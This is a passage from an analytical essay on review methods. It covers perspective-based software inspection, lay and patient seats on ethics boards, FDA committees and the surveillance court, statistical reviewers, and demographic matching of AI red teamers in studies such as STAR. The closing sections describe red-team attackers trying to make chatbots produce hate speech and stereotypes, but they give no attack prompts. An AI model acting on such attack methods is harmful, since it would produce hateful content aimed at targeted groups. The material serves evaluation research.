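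*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, a 2015 post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalyses the data from Basili and colleagues' paper of the same name, using a statistical model that allows for repeated measurements of the same person. Readers found a higher percentage of defects in the first document of each day, and perspective-based reading made no noticeable difference. This weakens Basili and colleagues' case but doesn't refute it, because the model covers individuals and they expected the benefit to appear mainly in teams.

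### Practitioners, Bosch developers and interface inspectors

Two later experiments dealt with the practice problem by having half of the participants start with each method. The first, *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999), studied 18 practitioners on a training course, most of whom had worked as programmers. The practitioners inspected design diagrams for two systems, a web quiz and a shop's sales system, each with about 20 defects. Every team of three used a checklist on one system and the perspectives of a designer, a tester and an implementer on the other.

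Teams found 58% of the defects when they read from assigned perspectives and 43% when they used checklists. Perspective reading also took less time, at 56 minutes of work per defect against 132. Part of the difference came from meetings, which took 13 minutes per defect instead of 47. The researchers had predicted shorter meetings because readers who had worked actively with the diagrams would understand them better and need less time to explain what they had found. The size of the advantage is very uncertain because there were only six teams.

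The other experiment involved 60 developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany, who inspected code in pairs. One member of each pair, the code analyst, wrote down what each function did and compared this with the specification. The other, the tester, invented test cases and worked through the code by hand to see what it would produce. Laitenberger and colleagues ran the experiment three times, with 20 developers each time. Average detection rates ranged from 58% to 78%, and perspective pairs did better every time, although the difference in the second run was not statistically significant by itself.

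The combined effect was 1.08 standard deviations, which would usually count as large. But the figure is adjusted because the same pairs used both methods, and this adjustment makes the effect look bigger than it would against the ordinary spread between pairs. The published statistics imply that the share of defects found rose by roughly 13, 9 and 15 percentage points in the three runs, or about one more defect per pair in a module with ten.

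Zhang, Basili and Shneiderman applied the idea to screens instead of documents in *Perspective-based Usability Inspection*. They asked 24 professionals at a government organisation to inspect two versions of an online form. Half used heuristic evaluation, judging the interface against general principles such as consistency. Of the other half, four looked at the forms as a novice user, four as an expert user, and four with a focus on the errors that users might make. The table compares how many problems of each kind the two groups found.

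| Kind of problem | Form | Found using general principles | Found by inspectors with the matching role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice use | A | 8.0% | 18.5% |
| Novice use | B | 11.7% | 26.3% |
| Expert use | A | 15.9% | 20.5% |
| Expert use | B | 14.9% | 28.0% |
| Error handling | A | 14.3% | 33.9% |
| Error handling | B | 9.0% | 29.3% |

The gains for novice use and error handling were significant, but those for expert use were not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the inspectors were experts themselves and already noticed what would bother an expert. If so, an assigned viewpoint helps most when it differs from the reviewer's own. Three inspectors with different roles together found 27.7% of the problems in one form and 32.8% in the other, while three inspectors using general principles found 21.8% and 24.1%.

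The researchers compiled their list of problems in these forms from reports by two outside experts, seven students in a pilot study, and the participants themselves, rather than planting the problems. The list would therefore omit any problem that would defeat a real novice but that none of these people thought of, so the professionals' success at playing novices may be overstated. The group with assigned roles also happened to include three cognitive researchers, while the other group had one.

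### Studies that found no advantage

*Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) tested whether inspectors reading as users, designers and testers find different defects, which is one way perspectives could help a team. Thirty students at Lund University in Sweden inspected NASA's cash machine and parking garage documents. Ten students took each perspective, five on each document. The three perspectives did not differ significantly in the share of defects found, the number found per hour or which defects were found. In each document, the students found 24 defects, ten of which were found from all three perspectives.

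The Lund researchers published each student's findings, so we can calculate how mixed and uniform teams would have done. On the parking garage document, three readers with different perspectives would have found an average of 14.3 of the 30 known defects. Three readers with the same perspective would also have found 14.3. On the cash machine document, the averages are 15.4 for mixed teams and 15.0 for uniform ones, out of 29. (This leaves out one student, whose 13 finds are missing from the detailed table.)

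The experiment could still have missed smaller differences between the perspectives. Regnell and colleagues ran a simulation to check their statistical test. The test detected a difference in every simulated case only when readers were over 30 percentage points more likely to find their own kind of defect than other kinds, or over 20 points when detection rates were low. They concluded that the test could detect relatively small differences, but even 20 points is large when the average student found about 25% of all defects. The simulation also assumed ten readers per perspective on one document, twice as many as in the experiment.

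*An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading* describes an experiment at Osaka University in Japan in which Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues gave 59 students design diagrams with 15 planted defects. Individuals found almost the same share of defects with either method, 70% with checklists and 69% with perspectives, but simulated teams of three did better with checklists. Perspective readers finished 18% sooner but took ten minutes per defect, compared with six for checklist readers.

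However, checklist readers received all the diagrams, while perspective readers received only those relevant to their role. The 69% seems to refer to defects in the perspective readers' diagrams, because 51 minutes at ten minutes per defect gives only about five defects, a third of the total.

This arrangement put perspective teams at a disadvantage. Four defects were in diagrams that only the user received, and three were in diagrams that only the implementer received. Suppose every reader has a 70% chance of finding any defect in the diagrams he or she receives. Three checklist readers would find each defect with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and would average 14.6 of the 15. A perspective team would have only one chance at seven of the defects. Even if all three members read everything else in full, the team would average

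8 × 0.973 + 7 × 0.7 ≈ 12.7

The checklist team would find almost two more defects even though its members were no better at spotting them. The result is therefore weak evidence against assigned viewpoints, but it shows the risk of dividing up a product so that only one reviewer sees each part.

*Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004) reports an experiment in which 54 undergraduates inspected design documents. Teams using checklists and teams using perspectives did not differ significantly. The teams found few new defects in meetings, but teams that met reported fewer false positives (supposed defects that were not real). Meetings may therefore help a team recognise which reported defects are real, even when they don't uncover more.

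Experiments on defect-based reading have also had mixed results. In the first, with 48 students in Maryland, it beat both ad hoc reading and checklists, and researchers repeated this result with 18 professionals at Lucent Technologies. But Regnell and colleagues describe two European experiments that found no advantage and a third in which the result depended on the document. One explanation is that the American participants knew the notation better. They were also more likely to know cruise control, the subject of one of the documents, because it was more common in American cars. If that is right, readers need some knowledge of the subject before the assignment can help.

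In a meta-analysis of the available experiments, *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, Ciolkowski (2009) found no clear overall benefit. Teams that read requirements documents from different perspectives did better than teams that read without a set method, but worse than teams that used checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias.

Such bias can arise without dishonesty, because a researcher who believes in perspectives may write excellent instructions for them and a mediocre checklist. Laitenberger, who had worked on the NASA study, helped prepare both the checklists and the perspectives for the experiments with the 18 practitioners and at Bosch. The Osaka researchers wrote their checklist with the known weaknesses of checklists in mind. Ciolkowski's finding about checklists concerned requirements documents, so the favourable results for design diagrams and code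 may still be right, but researchers with no stake in the method need to confirm them.

### Is it the viewpoint or the procedure?

A perspective reader receives both a viewpoint and a procedure for working through the document. In many of the favourable experiments, the comparison group had neither. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave inspectors using heuristic evaluation a list of principles but no steps to follow. Perspective readers might do better simply because writing a manual or a set of tests forces them to read carefully.

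The NASA figures can be used to roughly separate the two explanations. Better individual reading would help a team even if its members all found the same kinds of defects, while different viewpoints should reduce the overlap between members. On the generic documents in 1995, a reader using the usual method found 24.6% of the defects on average. Under the coverage formula, three such readers would find 57.2% if they missed defects independently, but the simulated teams found only 48.2%, 9.0 percentage points less, because people tend to miss the same difficult defects. For perspective readers, the formula gives 68.8% and the teams found 62.4%, a shortfall of 6.4 points.

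The shortfall therefore shrank by 2.6 points, and we can attribute that part of the teams' 14.2-point gain to reduced overlap. The other 11.6 points came from individuals finding more. On NASA's own documents that year, reduced overlap accounts for about half of a gain of only six points. The shortfall also shrank in both 1994 comparisons, so different viewpoints may have helped a little each time.

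*Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile, Mallardo and colleagues, 2004) tested the procedure separately from the perspectives. The researchers assigned perspectives to 43 graduate students in Italy and gave some step-by-step guidance and others only a focused checklist for their viewpoint. They found no evidence that the guidance affected how many defects the students found or how efficiently they worked, and students accepted the focused checklists more readily. An earlier experiment with 48 students in Trondheim, Norway, compared NASA's instructions with a more detailed version. According to Regnell and colleagues, the extra detail made readers slower but did not improve their detection rates.

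The benefit probably doesn't come entirely from detailed procedures, since adding more procedure did not help. It probably doesn't come entirely from viewpoints either, since the Lund students found much the same defects whichever viewpoint they had. Perhaps a narrow task helps people concentrate, and many different narrow tasks would work. A less experienced NASA developer liked having a perspective for this reason, adding, "I get confused trying to wear all the hats!" Some of the favourable results may also be due to practice or bias, which would leave less benefit to explain.

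An experiment could settle much of this by giving some teams different viewpoints and others a shared one, and giving some teams of each kind a procedure. All teams would get the same documents and reading time. For now, the usability experiment is the best evidence that a viewpoint can redirect attention, because people playing novices found more than twice as many novice problems as the comparison group.

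Reviewers who concentrate on one kind of defect may also miss fewer common flaws than the example with ten flaws assumed. In the Maryland experiment, readers assigned a class of defects found more of that class than people using the other methods, and about as many other defects. In the usability experiment, inspectors with assigned roles also found slightly more problems overall. If a special duty doesn't reduce the number of common flaws a reviewer catches, an assigned outsider can add more than the example suggests, though an insider might still add more than the outsider.

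At NASA, developers who had spent more years as designers, testers or users did not find more defects when they read from that perspective. Some experienced people went back to their old habits, and one said, "I reverted to what I normally do." In a later Maryland experiment with 66 students, perspective-based reading significantly helped those with low or medium experience but not those with high experience. These results suggest that software developers can adopt one another's viewpoints without having held the job, but those viewpoints are much closer to their own than the viewpoint of someone with an eating disorder.

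### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Outside experiments, nobody knows how many defects a document contains. Inspectors can estimate the number from how far their findings overlap, using a method called capture-recapture, which biologists also use to count animals. Suppose one reader finds 20 defects, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second reader has found ten of the first reader's 20, or half. If the second reader is equally good at finding the rest, the 15 defects on that reader's list are also half of the total, so the total is

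20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two readers have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so an estimated five remain unfound. A manager could use this estimate to decide whether to pay for another inspection.

The calculation works only if finding a defect is no more or less likely for the second reader when the first has found it. Specialised readers break this assumption. If the same two people had only three defects in common, the estimate would be

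20 × 15 / 3 = 100

Suppose one inspector reads as a user and finds 20 defects, another reads as a tester and finds 15, and three defects are on both lists. Multiplying 20 by 15 and dividing by three gives an estimate of 100 defects in the document, so the inspectors, who found 32 between them, would appear to have missed 68. But the overlap could be small because they were looking for different things. Suppose the document really has 40 defects, of which 20 matter mainly to users and 20 mainly to testers. The user finds 18 of the first kind and two of the second, while the tester finds two of the first kind and 13 of the second. On average, they would share 18 × 2/20 + 2 × 13/20 = 3.1 defects, so the estimate would be close to 100 even though only about eight defects remain. A team can avoid this error by having at least two people read from each perspective and making a separate estimate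 for each kind of defect.

Shared blind spots cause the opposite error, making the estimate too low. In the Lund experiment, two readers who took different perspectives on the parking garage document found an average of seven defects each, with about 2.6 in common. This gives an estimated total of 7 × 7 / 2.6, or about 19, but the document had 30 known defects. The perspectives were not different enough to inflate the estimate, and some defects were so hard to see that few readers found them.

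For a red team, underestimating the number of flaws is more dangerous than overestimating it. If two engineers test a chatbot and report nearly the same flaws, the estimated total will be close to the number they found. A harm that neither engineer can recognise will be missing from both lists and won't affect the estimate, however common it is among the chatbot's users.

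## Seats reserved for patients, lay members and specialists

Some institutions guard against shared blind spots by reserving a place for someone outside the usual group of reviewers. In the United States, lay people have places on research ethics boards, patients and consumers on drug committees, and outside lawyers in a secret surveillance court. Some medical journals also send papers to a statistician. These arrangements combine recruitment with assignment, because organisers choose a particular kind of person and expect them to supply a particular viewpoint.

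### Lay members of research ethics boards

An institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded American research on people before it begins. The board examines the study plan, called the protocol, and the consent form that volunteers sign, and it can demand changes to both. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), every board must include a non-scientist, meaning someone whose main interests lie outside science, and an unaffiliated member, who has no tie to the institution either personally or through close family. Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, reports that an office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets one person fill both seats.

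The non-scientist has some formal power, since a panel cannot approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist attends. But approval requires only a majority, so the other members can outvote the non-scientist. The unaffiliated member does not have to attend.

A board that reviews research on prisoners must include a prisoner, or a prisoners' representative with suitable background and experience. For other vulnerable groups, such as children, the board only has to consider including someone who knows the group and has worked with it. The studies described here cover lay members in general, so they do not show how well the prisoner's seat works.

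Klitzman interviewed 46 people, mostly chairs and administrators, from 34 institutions between 2007 and 2009. Some boards had lay members lead the review of a whole protocol, while others had them read only the consent form. One chair said that doctors find it very hard to read a form as someone with a sixth-grade education would, so the board asks its lay members whether the form is clear and postpones the study if it isn't.

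Lay members are useful in reviewing consent forms because they know less than the other members, but many may still know too much. Klitzman summarises an earlier survey by Sengupta and Lo in which 72% of 32 non-scientific and unaffiliated members held advanced degrees. They probably found consent forms much easier to read than many volunteers do.

There is little direct evidence on how often lay members speak. One measurement comes from a different kind of panel, which advised a community health centre on helping patients stop smoking.

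*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* reports that the patient on the study's board spoke for 26 minutes across the meetings, about 6% of the total time and about 12% of the time board members spent talking. The clinician spoke for nearly the same time, 29 minutes, while administrators and front-line staff each spoke for more than 80 minutes. In the final meeting the patient spoke for twice the usual time, so patients may speak more with experience.

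Lay members' accounts of how colleagues treat them vary. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* describes a survey of 28 non-scientists on the NIH's own boards, who said they contributed actively and others listened. But 88% of the people Sengupta and Lo surveyed had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more education for the role.

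Lay people may also judge risks differently. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* cites a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than they would be rated under federal rules. This difference does not show whose ratings were more accurate.

None of these studies counts how many protocols lay members changed. Klitzman relied on interviews and did not observe meetings or examine records. He adds that, anecdotally, some boards have demanded consent from every member, investigator and funder before letting researchers observe meetings. A board could answer much of this question itself by recording who proposed each change it required.

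### Patients and consumers on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults outside committees on difficult decisions, such as whether to approve a drug. By law, its drug committees include a consumer representative. Since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives to speak for people affected by the condition under discussion. Both kinds of representative can vote on drug committees, but consumer representatives cannot vote on medical device panels.

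Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. The average meeting had one patient representative and one consumer representative. In the 88 meetings covered by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, the median committee had 15 members. On a committee of that size, the two representatives would hold about 13% of the votes.

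Two votes can reverse the majority among the other 13 members only if those members split seven to six. If each of the 13 independently supports approval with probability 0.5, the chance of such a split is

2 × 1,716 / 2¹³ ≈ 0.42

where 1,716 is the number of ways to choose six people from 13. If each supports approval with probability 0.8, the chance drops to about 0.03. The representatives' votes therefore matter mainly when the experts are divided, and otherwise they have to persuade people.

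It is unclear whether these representatives vote differently from the experts. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, did not analyse their influence separately. The study of temporary members found that their recommendations matched the FDA's later action in 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. This difference could be due to chance. The comparison also does not isolate patients' votes, because the FDA brings in experts as temporary members too.

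More is known about how much different members speak. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* analysed 49 meetings. After adjustment for other characteristics, biostatisticians spoke 373 more words than physicians, while other non-physician voting members spoke 213 fewer. Women spoke 187 fewer words than men. These figures exclude the consumer representatives, who had no vote.

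Patients without a seat on a panel can speak at its public hearing, but they rarely get questions. Voting members spoke during the hearing's question period at ten of the 49 meetings and questioned patient speakers at two. Voting members spoke 77% of their words during the panel's own deliberations, which patients can join only if they have a seat.

The FDA can reject a committee's advice, but its decisions matched 75 of the 88 recommendations from 2017 to 2021. The longer study found that when the two disagreed, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. When it approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually did so without calling the advisers back.

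In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, told the agency to keep employees of regulated companies off the committees wherever the law allowed. Makary resigned in May 2026. On 30 September, under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, the FDA (2026) announced a national recruitment drive, with separate calls for scientific experts and consumer representatives. Diamantas has since resigned too, and Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, report that Sara Brenner will take over. It is too early to tell whether the drive will change who sits on the committees.

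### Outside lawyers in a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether American agencies may conduct certain kinds of surveillance. It usually hears only from the government, because warning the target would undermine the surveillance. A 2015 law lets the court appoint an outside lawyer as an *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court. The amicus can argue for privacy and civil liberties, explain technology, or address other issues the judges want help with.

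The court must appoint an amicus when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may appoint one in other cases. In 2024 Congress added a similar duty for reviews of surveillance under Section 702, a law that allows agencies to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The court can decline to appoint an amicus in those reviews if the appointment would probably cause undue delay.

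An amicus can see the application, relevant legal precedents and any other material the court considers relevant to the task. Access to classified material requires a security clearance and must be consistent with national security, and the government can withhold privileged information. An amicus has no vote and no right to appeal. The judges decide when an amicus joins a case to present an opposing view, and they control much of the material the amicus can use. The old Promoter of the Faith, by contrast, took part in every case.

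The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports that the court appointed five lawyers as amici a total of seven times in 2024. That year, the court never found that a required appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. It received 352 applications, not counting those under Section 702. Amici took part in at most 2% of them, even if each appointment concerned a different application.

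The court still modified or partly denied 84 of the 351 applications it finished deciding, or about a quarter. It must have made most of these changes without an amicus, because it made only seven appointments. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court modified or denied, at least in part, 100 of 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. Judges can therefore challenge the government without an appointed opponent, but these numbers don't measure how many more problems an opponent would have found.

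Secrecy makes an amicus's influence hard to assess. In March 2026 the court approved the Section 702 programme for a further period. The 2024 law required it to appoint an amicus unless it found a reason not to. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, sued in November to obtain the court's opinion. Until the government releases it, outsiders cannot compare any amicus's arguments with the judge's response.

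### Randomised trials of statistical reviewers

Reviewers are easier to test at a journal than at a court, because a journal handles many papers and can choose at random which ones get an extra specialist. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of this kind at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomly assigned each paper to get an additional statistical reviewer, a suggestion that the clinical reviewers use a reporting checklist, both, or neither.

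Of 129 papers in the trial, 115 completed the process. Two of the researchers scored each paper before and after review without knowing which group it belonged to. They rated 36 features from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 36 to 180. The average total before review was 84.5.

| | No checklist suggested | Checklist suggested |
|---|---|---|
| **Two clinical reviewers** | 32 papers | 28 papers |
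| **Two clinical reviewers and a statistician** | 30 papers | 25 papers |

Papers improved by an average of 4.5 and 4.7 points in the two groups without a statistician, and by 9.1 and 11.3 points in the two groups with a statistician. The estimated effect of the statistician was 5.5 points, which more than doubled the improvement but was only 3.8% of the scale's range.

The published 95% confidence interval for this effect, 4.3 to 6.7, looks too narrow. Cobo and colleagues give 6.4 as the standard deviation of the improvement. With 55 papers in the groups with a statistician and 60 in the others, the usual formula gives a margin of

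1.96 × 6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60) ≈ 2.3

or an interval of about 3.2 to 7.8. The effect remains clearly positive. By the same calculation, the checklist's estimated effect of 0.9 points could be anything from a small harm to a gain of about three points, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

The papers with a statistician also had three reviewers instead of two, and a third clinician might have helped too. Some of the largest gains were in quantitative methods and study design, which suggests that expertise mattered. But reporting also became clearer, and any careful reader might have helped with that. Giving the comparison papers a third clinical reviewer would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of an extra reviewer.

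An earlier trial of 43 papers by the same team had found no significant effect on its main outcome. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined that trial with the relevant groups from the later one, for a total of 105 papers, and found a pooled effect of 0.58 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). Both trials took place at the same journal, so the gains may be larger or smaller at other journals.

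These trials compare recruiting a specialist with instructing the existing reviewers, which the software inspection experiments could not do. However, the instruction was weak, because the clinical reviewers received only a letter suggesting guidelines and nobody checked whether they used them. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports a better result with stronger instruction. Junior researchers given training and an online checklist tool detected inadequate reporting of clinical trials more accurately than journals' usual process did. Training and a good tool may therefore replace some expertise when the flaws are known in advance.

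### Tokenism, representation and capture

A common objection to reserved seats is tokenism, which means including people for appearance without giving them real influence. This happens on some ethics boards. Most community members Klitzman heard about received little or no orientation, and one interviewee remembered being told, "Just do what everyone else is doing." Seats without a vote can also be token. In *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany*, a non-voting member of a medicines committee said they felt "not a real member", and some non-voting members missed most meetings.

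The experience of the NIH's non-scientists suggests that a lone lay member can be more than a token. Some boards ask lay members for their views, give those views extra weight or pay the members for their time. One institution with about 220 board members hired somebody full-time to recruit and train them. A second lay member might also help, but in jury research, Elder and colleagues found that a second person of colour did not reduce the gap in speaking.

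Another objection is that one person cannot speak for a varied group. Klitzman describes a board that relied on an American Indian adviser who turned out to know little about research in Indian communities. Even a well-informed representative has limited experience. Suppose each patient can recognise 30% of the harms a drug might cause to people with the same disease. Two patients with independent experiences would recognise 51% (1 − 0.7²), and three about 66%.

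It can help to change the representative to suit the case. The FDA used 98 patient representatives over 233 meetings, but only 39 consumer representatives over 224. Having more patient representatives makes it easier to match them to the disease under discussion. Other tasks hardly require representation. For example, a lay reader can notice that a consent form is confusing without speaking for every volunteer.

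Capture is harder to prevent. It occurs when the institution or industry under review gains influence over the people meant to provide an outside view. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining an ethics board as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist. He joined after talking with his own doctor, who headed the board. Klitzman interviewed a community member who had once administered and chaired the same board and now worked for a company whose studies it reviewed. Such people may be excellent reviewers, but they are unlikely to notice what only an outsider would.

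Kanter and Mankowitz found that 38% of FDA meetings included a patient or consumer representative who was active in an advocacy group with pharmaceutical funding. In 10.7% of meetings, the group had received money from the company whose product was under review. Both figures are probably underestimates, because some groups do not publish their donors. The representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meetings.

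The study did not test whether these ties changed anyone's vote. Excluding everyone with a tie could deprive the committees of knowledge, since people who lead patient groups may have heard from many patients. Publishing the groups' donors would let the committees keep a representative's advice and let other members consider the donors when weighing it.

Experts' seats are open to similar problems. In June, Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* on the membership of a panel that would consider easing restrictions on several unapproved drugs. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Despite what Fidler (2026) describes in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* as a lack of substantive evidence, the panel backed wider use of four peptides, by margins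 so narrow that the choice of a few members could have decided the votes.

### Access, independence, votes and answers

The seats give their holders different combinations of power:

| Seat | Access | Independence | Vote | Right to a written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay member of an ethics board | Whole protocol or mainly the consent form, depending on the board | The unaffiliated member cannot work for the institution, but the non-scientist can | Yes | None for the individual member |
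| Patient or consumer representative on an FDA drug committee | Committee's evidence and discussion | Often has ties to groups with industry funding | Yes | None |
| Amicus in the surveillance court | Material the court considers relevant, within security limits | Outside lawyer, but the court makes the appointment | No | None, though a judge's opinion may address the arguments |
| Statistical reviewer | Whole paper | Outside the authors' team, but the editor makes the choice | No | Authors normally respond when they revise |

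The evidence of improving the work is strongest for statistical reviewers, even though they have no vote. Authors who want to publish have a strong reason to fix the problems a reviewer finds or explain why they disagree, much as the lawyer for a candidate for sainthood once had to answer the Promoter of the Faith. A lay member of an ethics board can vote against a study and lose without anyone addressing the objection. The comparison is not controlled, because statistical errors are also easier to demonstrate and correct than many ethical problems.

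An ethics board could test, with little extra work, whether it helps to have researchers answer the lay member's objections. For a random selection of studies, the lay member would write down any objections before the meeting, and the researchers would reply in writing before the vote. The board could then compare how many protocols and consent forms changed with and without this exchange, and ask independent readers whether the changes made the studies safer or easier to understand.

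## Matching AI red teamers to the groups at risk

Demographic matching applies the idea of a reserved seat to AI testing. For example, an organisation that wants to know whether a chatbot makes hateful remarks about Black women asks Black women to test it. They may work as attackers, who try to make the chatbot produce such remarks, or as annotators, who read the conversation afterwards and judge whether the chatbot broke a rule. In the most informative test so far, matching changed what annotators judged to be hateful but did not make attacks detectably more successful.

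### Who joined the early red teams

The first large exercises recruited too narrowly to match people to many kinds of harm. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's language models to say offensive or harmful things. Only 115 of the workers completed a demographic survey. Of those, 94 were White, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic, although Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population. About two thirds of the respondents had a college degree, twice the national share.

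Even these figures are a poor guide to who shaped the results, because about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not test whether a worker's background affected the kind of attack or its success. The workers also chose their own topics, so a low number of failures involving stereotypes about Asian men, for example, could mean either that the model was safe on that subject or that few workers had tried it.

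### How STAR assigned attackers and annotators

Researchers at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, designed a method that addresses both recruitment and the choice of topics. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. Of the 313 participants, all of whom lived in the United States, 225 attacked the model and 286 worked as annotators or arbitrators. Many did both.

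The attackers received instructions built from up to five parameters:

- the rule that the model should break
- how aggressively to push it
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information
- a topic, which the attacker chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

The fifteen possible targets were races, genders and combinations of the two, and included men and White people. Choosing targets at random spread the attacks fairly evenly, except where the researchers could not recruit enough members of a group. Only about six participants (1.9%) described themselves as non-binary, so very few people made the matched judgements about non-binary people.

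Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on it, and people outside the group carried out the rest. Both received the same kind of instructions, so the comparison shows what membership adds when attackers have already been told where to look.

Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". The researchers normally chose annotators from the targeted group, but gave some conversations to out-group annotators for comparison. In-group annotators alone rated 59% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, out-group annotators alone rated 24%, and both groups rated 17%.

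### Members judged hate speech more severely

The table shows how often annotators decided that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | Out-group annotators | In-group annotators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% | 0.37 |

Weidinger and colleagues also combine the two rules, but their combined figure for out-group annotators is unreliable. It is 30% in the text, 39% in the accompanying table and 38% in an appendix. If out-group annotators marked 41% of conversations of each kind, the combined rate must also be 41%, regardless of how many there were of each. The in-group figure is 45% in all three places, so the gap between the groups could be four to 15 points. The separate results for each rule are safer to use.

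It would also be a mistake to conclude that membership matters for hate speech and not for stereotypes. A gap of three points with a p-value of 0.37 implies a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the true gap for stereotypes could plausibly lie anywhere from −4 to +10 points. If the gap for hate speech is about equally uncertain, the six-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of

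√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7

and could easily be due to chance.

Even the hate speech result is less certain than its p-value suggests, for two reasons. Simple tests of this kind treat every rating as independent, but each annotator rated many conversations, so a few unusually strict annotators could produce part of the gap. In-group and out-group annotators also mostly rated different conversations. The 17% that both groups rated would give a cleaner comparison.

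The annotators' written explanations suggest that the two groups applied different standards. In-group members more often objected when the model alluded to their group indirectly or credited it with a flattering trait, such as a supposed talent. Outsiders more often objected when the model let a user's offensive remark pass without comment, and they more often cited a refusal or disclaimer as a reason for finding no fault with the model. The researchers identified these patterns by reading a sample, not by counting.

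### Members did not attack more successfully

In-group attackers made the model break the targeted rule in 26% of their conversations, compared with 29% for out-group attackers. When the researchers counted any broken rule, the figures were 41% and 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A large in-group advantage in breaking the targeted rule is unlikely, since the plausible range runs from about nine points worse to three points better. For breaking any rule, the advantage could be as large as 13 points.

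STAR found an effect of group membership on recognising problems but not on finding them. The researchers had expected members to know the stereotypes about their own group better, but outsiders who grew up in the same country have heard many of them too, and the instructions named both the group and the rule.

However, a success rate does not measure the range of failures found, because two attackers who each succeed in 30% of attempts may expose the same failures or completely different ones. STAR's fixed rules also gave members little opportunity to report kinds of harm the company had not thought of.

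Local knowledge matters more when nobody has listed the harms in advance. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Over 12 weeks, 524 people submitted 26,139 examples of harmful output from image generators. In Nigeria, some participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft, a connection an American reviewer would probably have missed. Other submissions involved broken religious norms and local customs that existing lists of harms do not cover.

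Rastogi and colleagues found that these local prompts were more culturally and linguistically varied than those from an earlier online challenge open to people anywhere. The comparison does not isolate the effect of who took part, because the students also received coaching. They attended workshops and got regular feedback from their supervisors. The researchers encouraged them to draw on their own lives and surroundings, and told them each month which submissions were novel and which were repetitive. Outsiders could not have followed the advice about local life, but the online participants might also have produced more varied work with that much coaching.

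### What arbitration does

When two STAR annotators differed by at least two steps on the four-point scale, an arbitrator read the conversation and both written explanations, then gave a third rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings instead of replacing them with a majority verdict.

Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes promotes them, and about whether an attacker who tricks the model is to blame for its answer. An arbitrator can tell from the annotators' explanations, but not from their ratings alone, whether they noticed different things or understood the rule differently. If the rule is unclear, the company can rewrite it.

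In arbitration, another person has to read a dissenting annotator's objection before adding a rating, which gives the dissenter something like the old Promoter of the Faith's right to be answered. Weidinger and colleagues report that arbitrators usually agreed with parts of both explanations and reasoned somewhat like judges writing a verdict. The researchers did not compare arbitration with a simpler method, such as adding a third rating without showing the explanations, so the effect of arbitration on the quality of verdicts is unknown.

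The procedure also misses some disagreements. If one annotator chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other "probably didn't", their verdicts are opposite but only one step apart, so nobody arbitrates. Arbitrators also don't review conversations that both annotators misjudge in the same way. Because the researchers also matched arbitrators to the targeted group, arbitration mostly settled disagreements among members of a group, not between members and outsiders.

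### Why the comparison of coverage is weak

Weidinger and colleagues also argue that their instructions produce broad and well-controlled coverage. They used software to map conversations by content, and sorted them into 20 clusters. The map included conversations from STAR, from Ganguli and colleagues' exercise and from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, as well as real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable.

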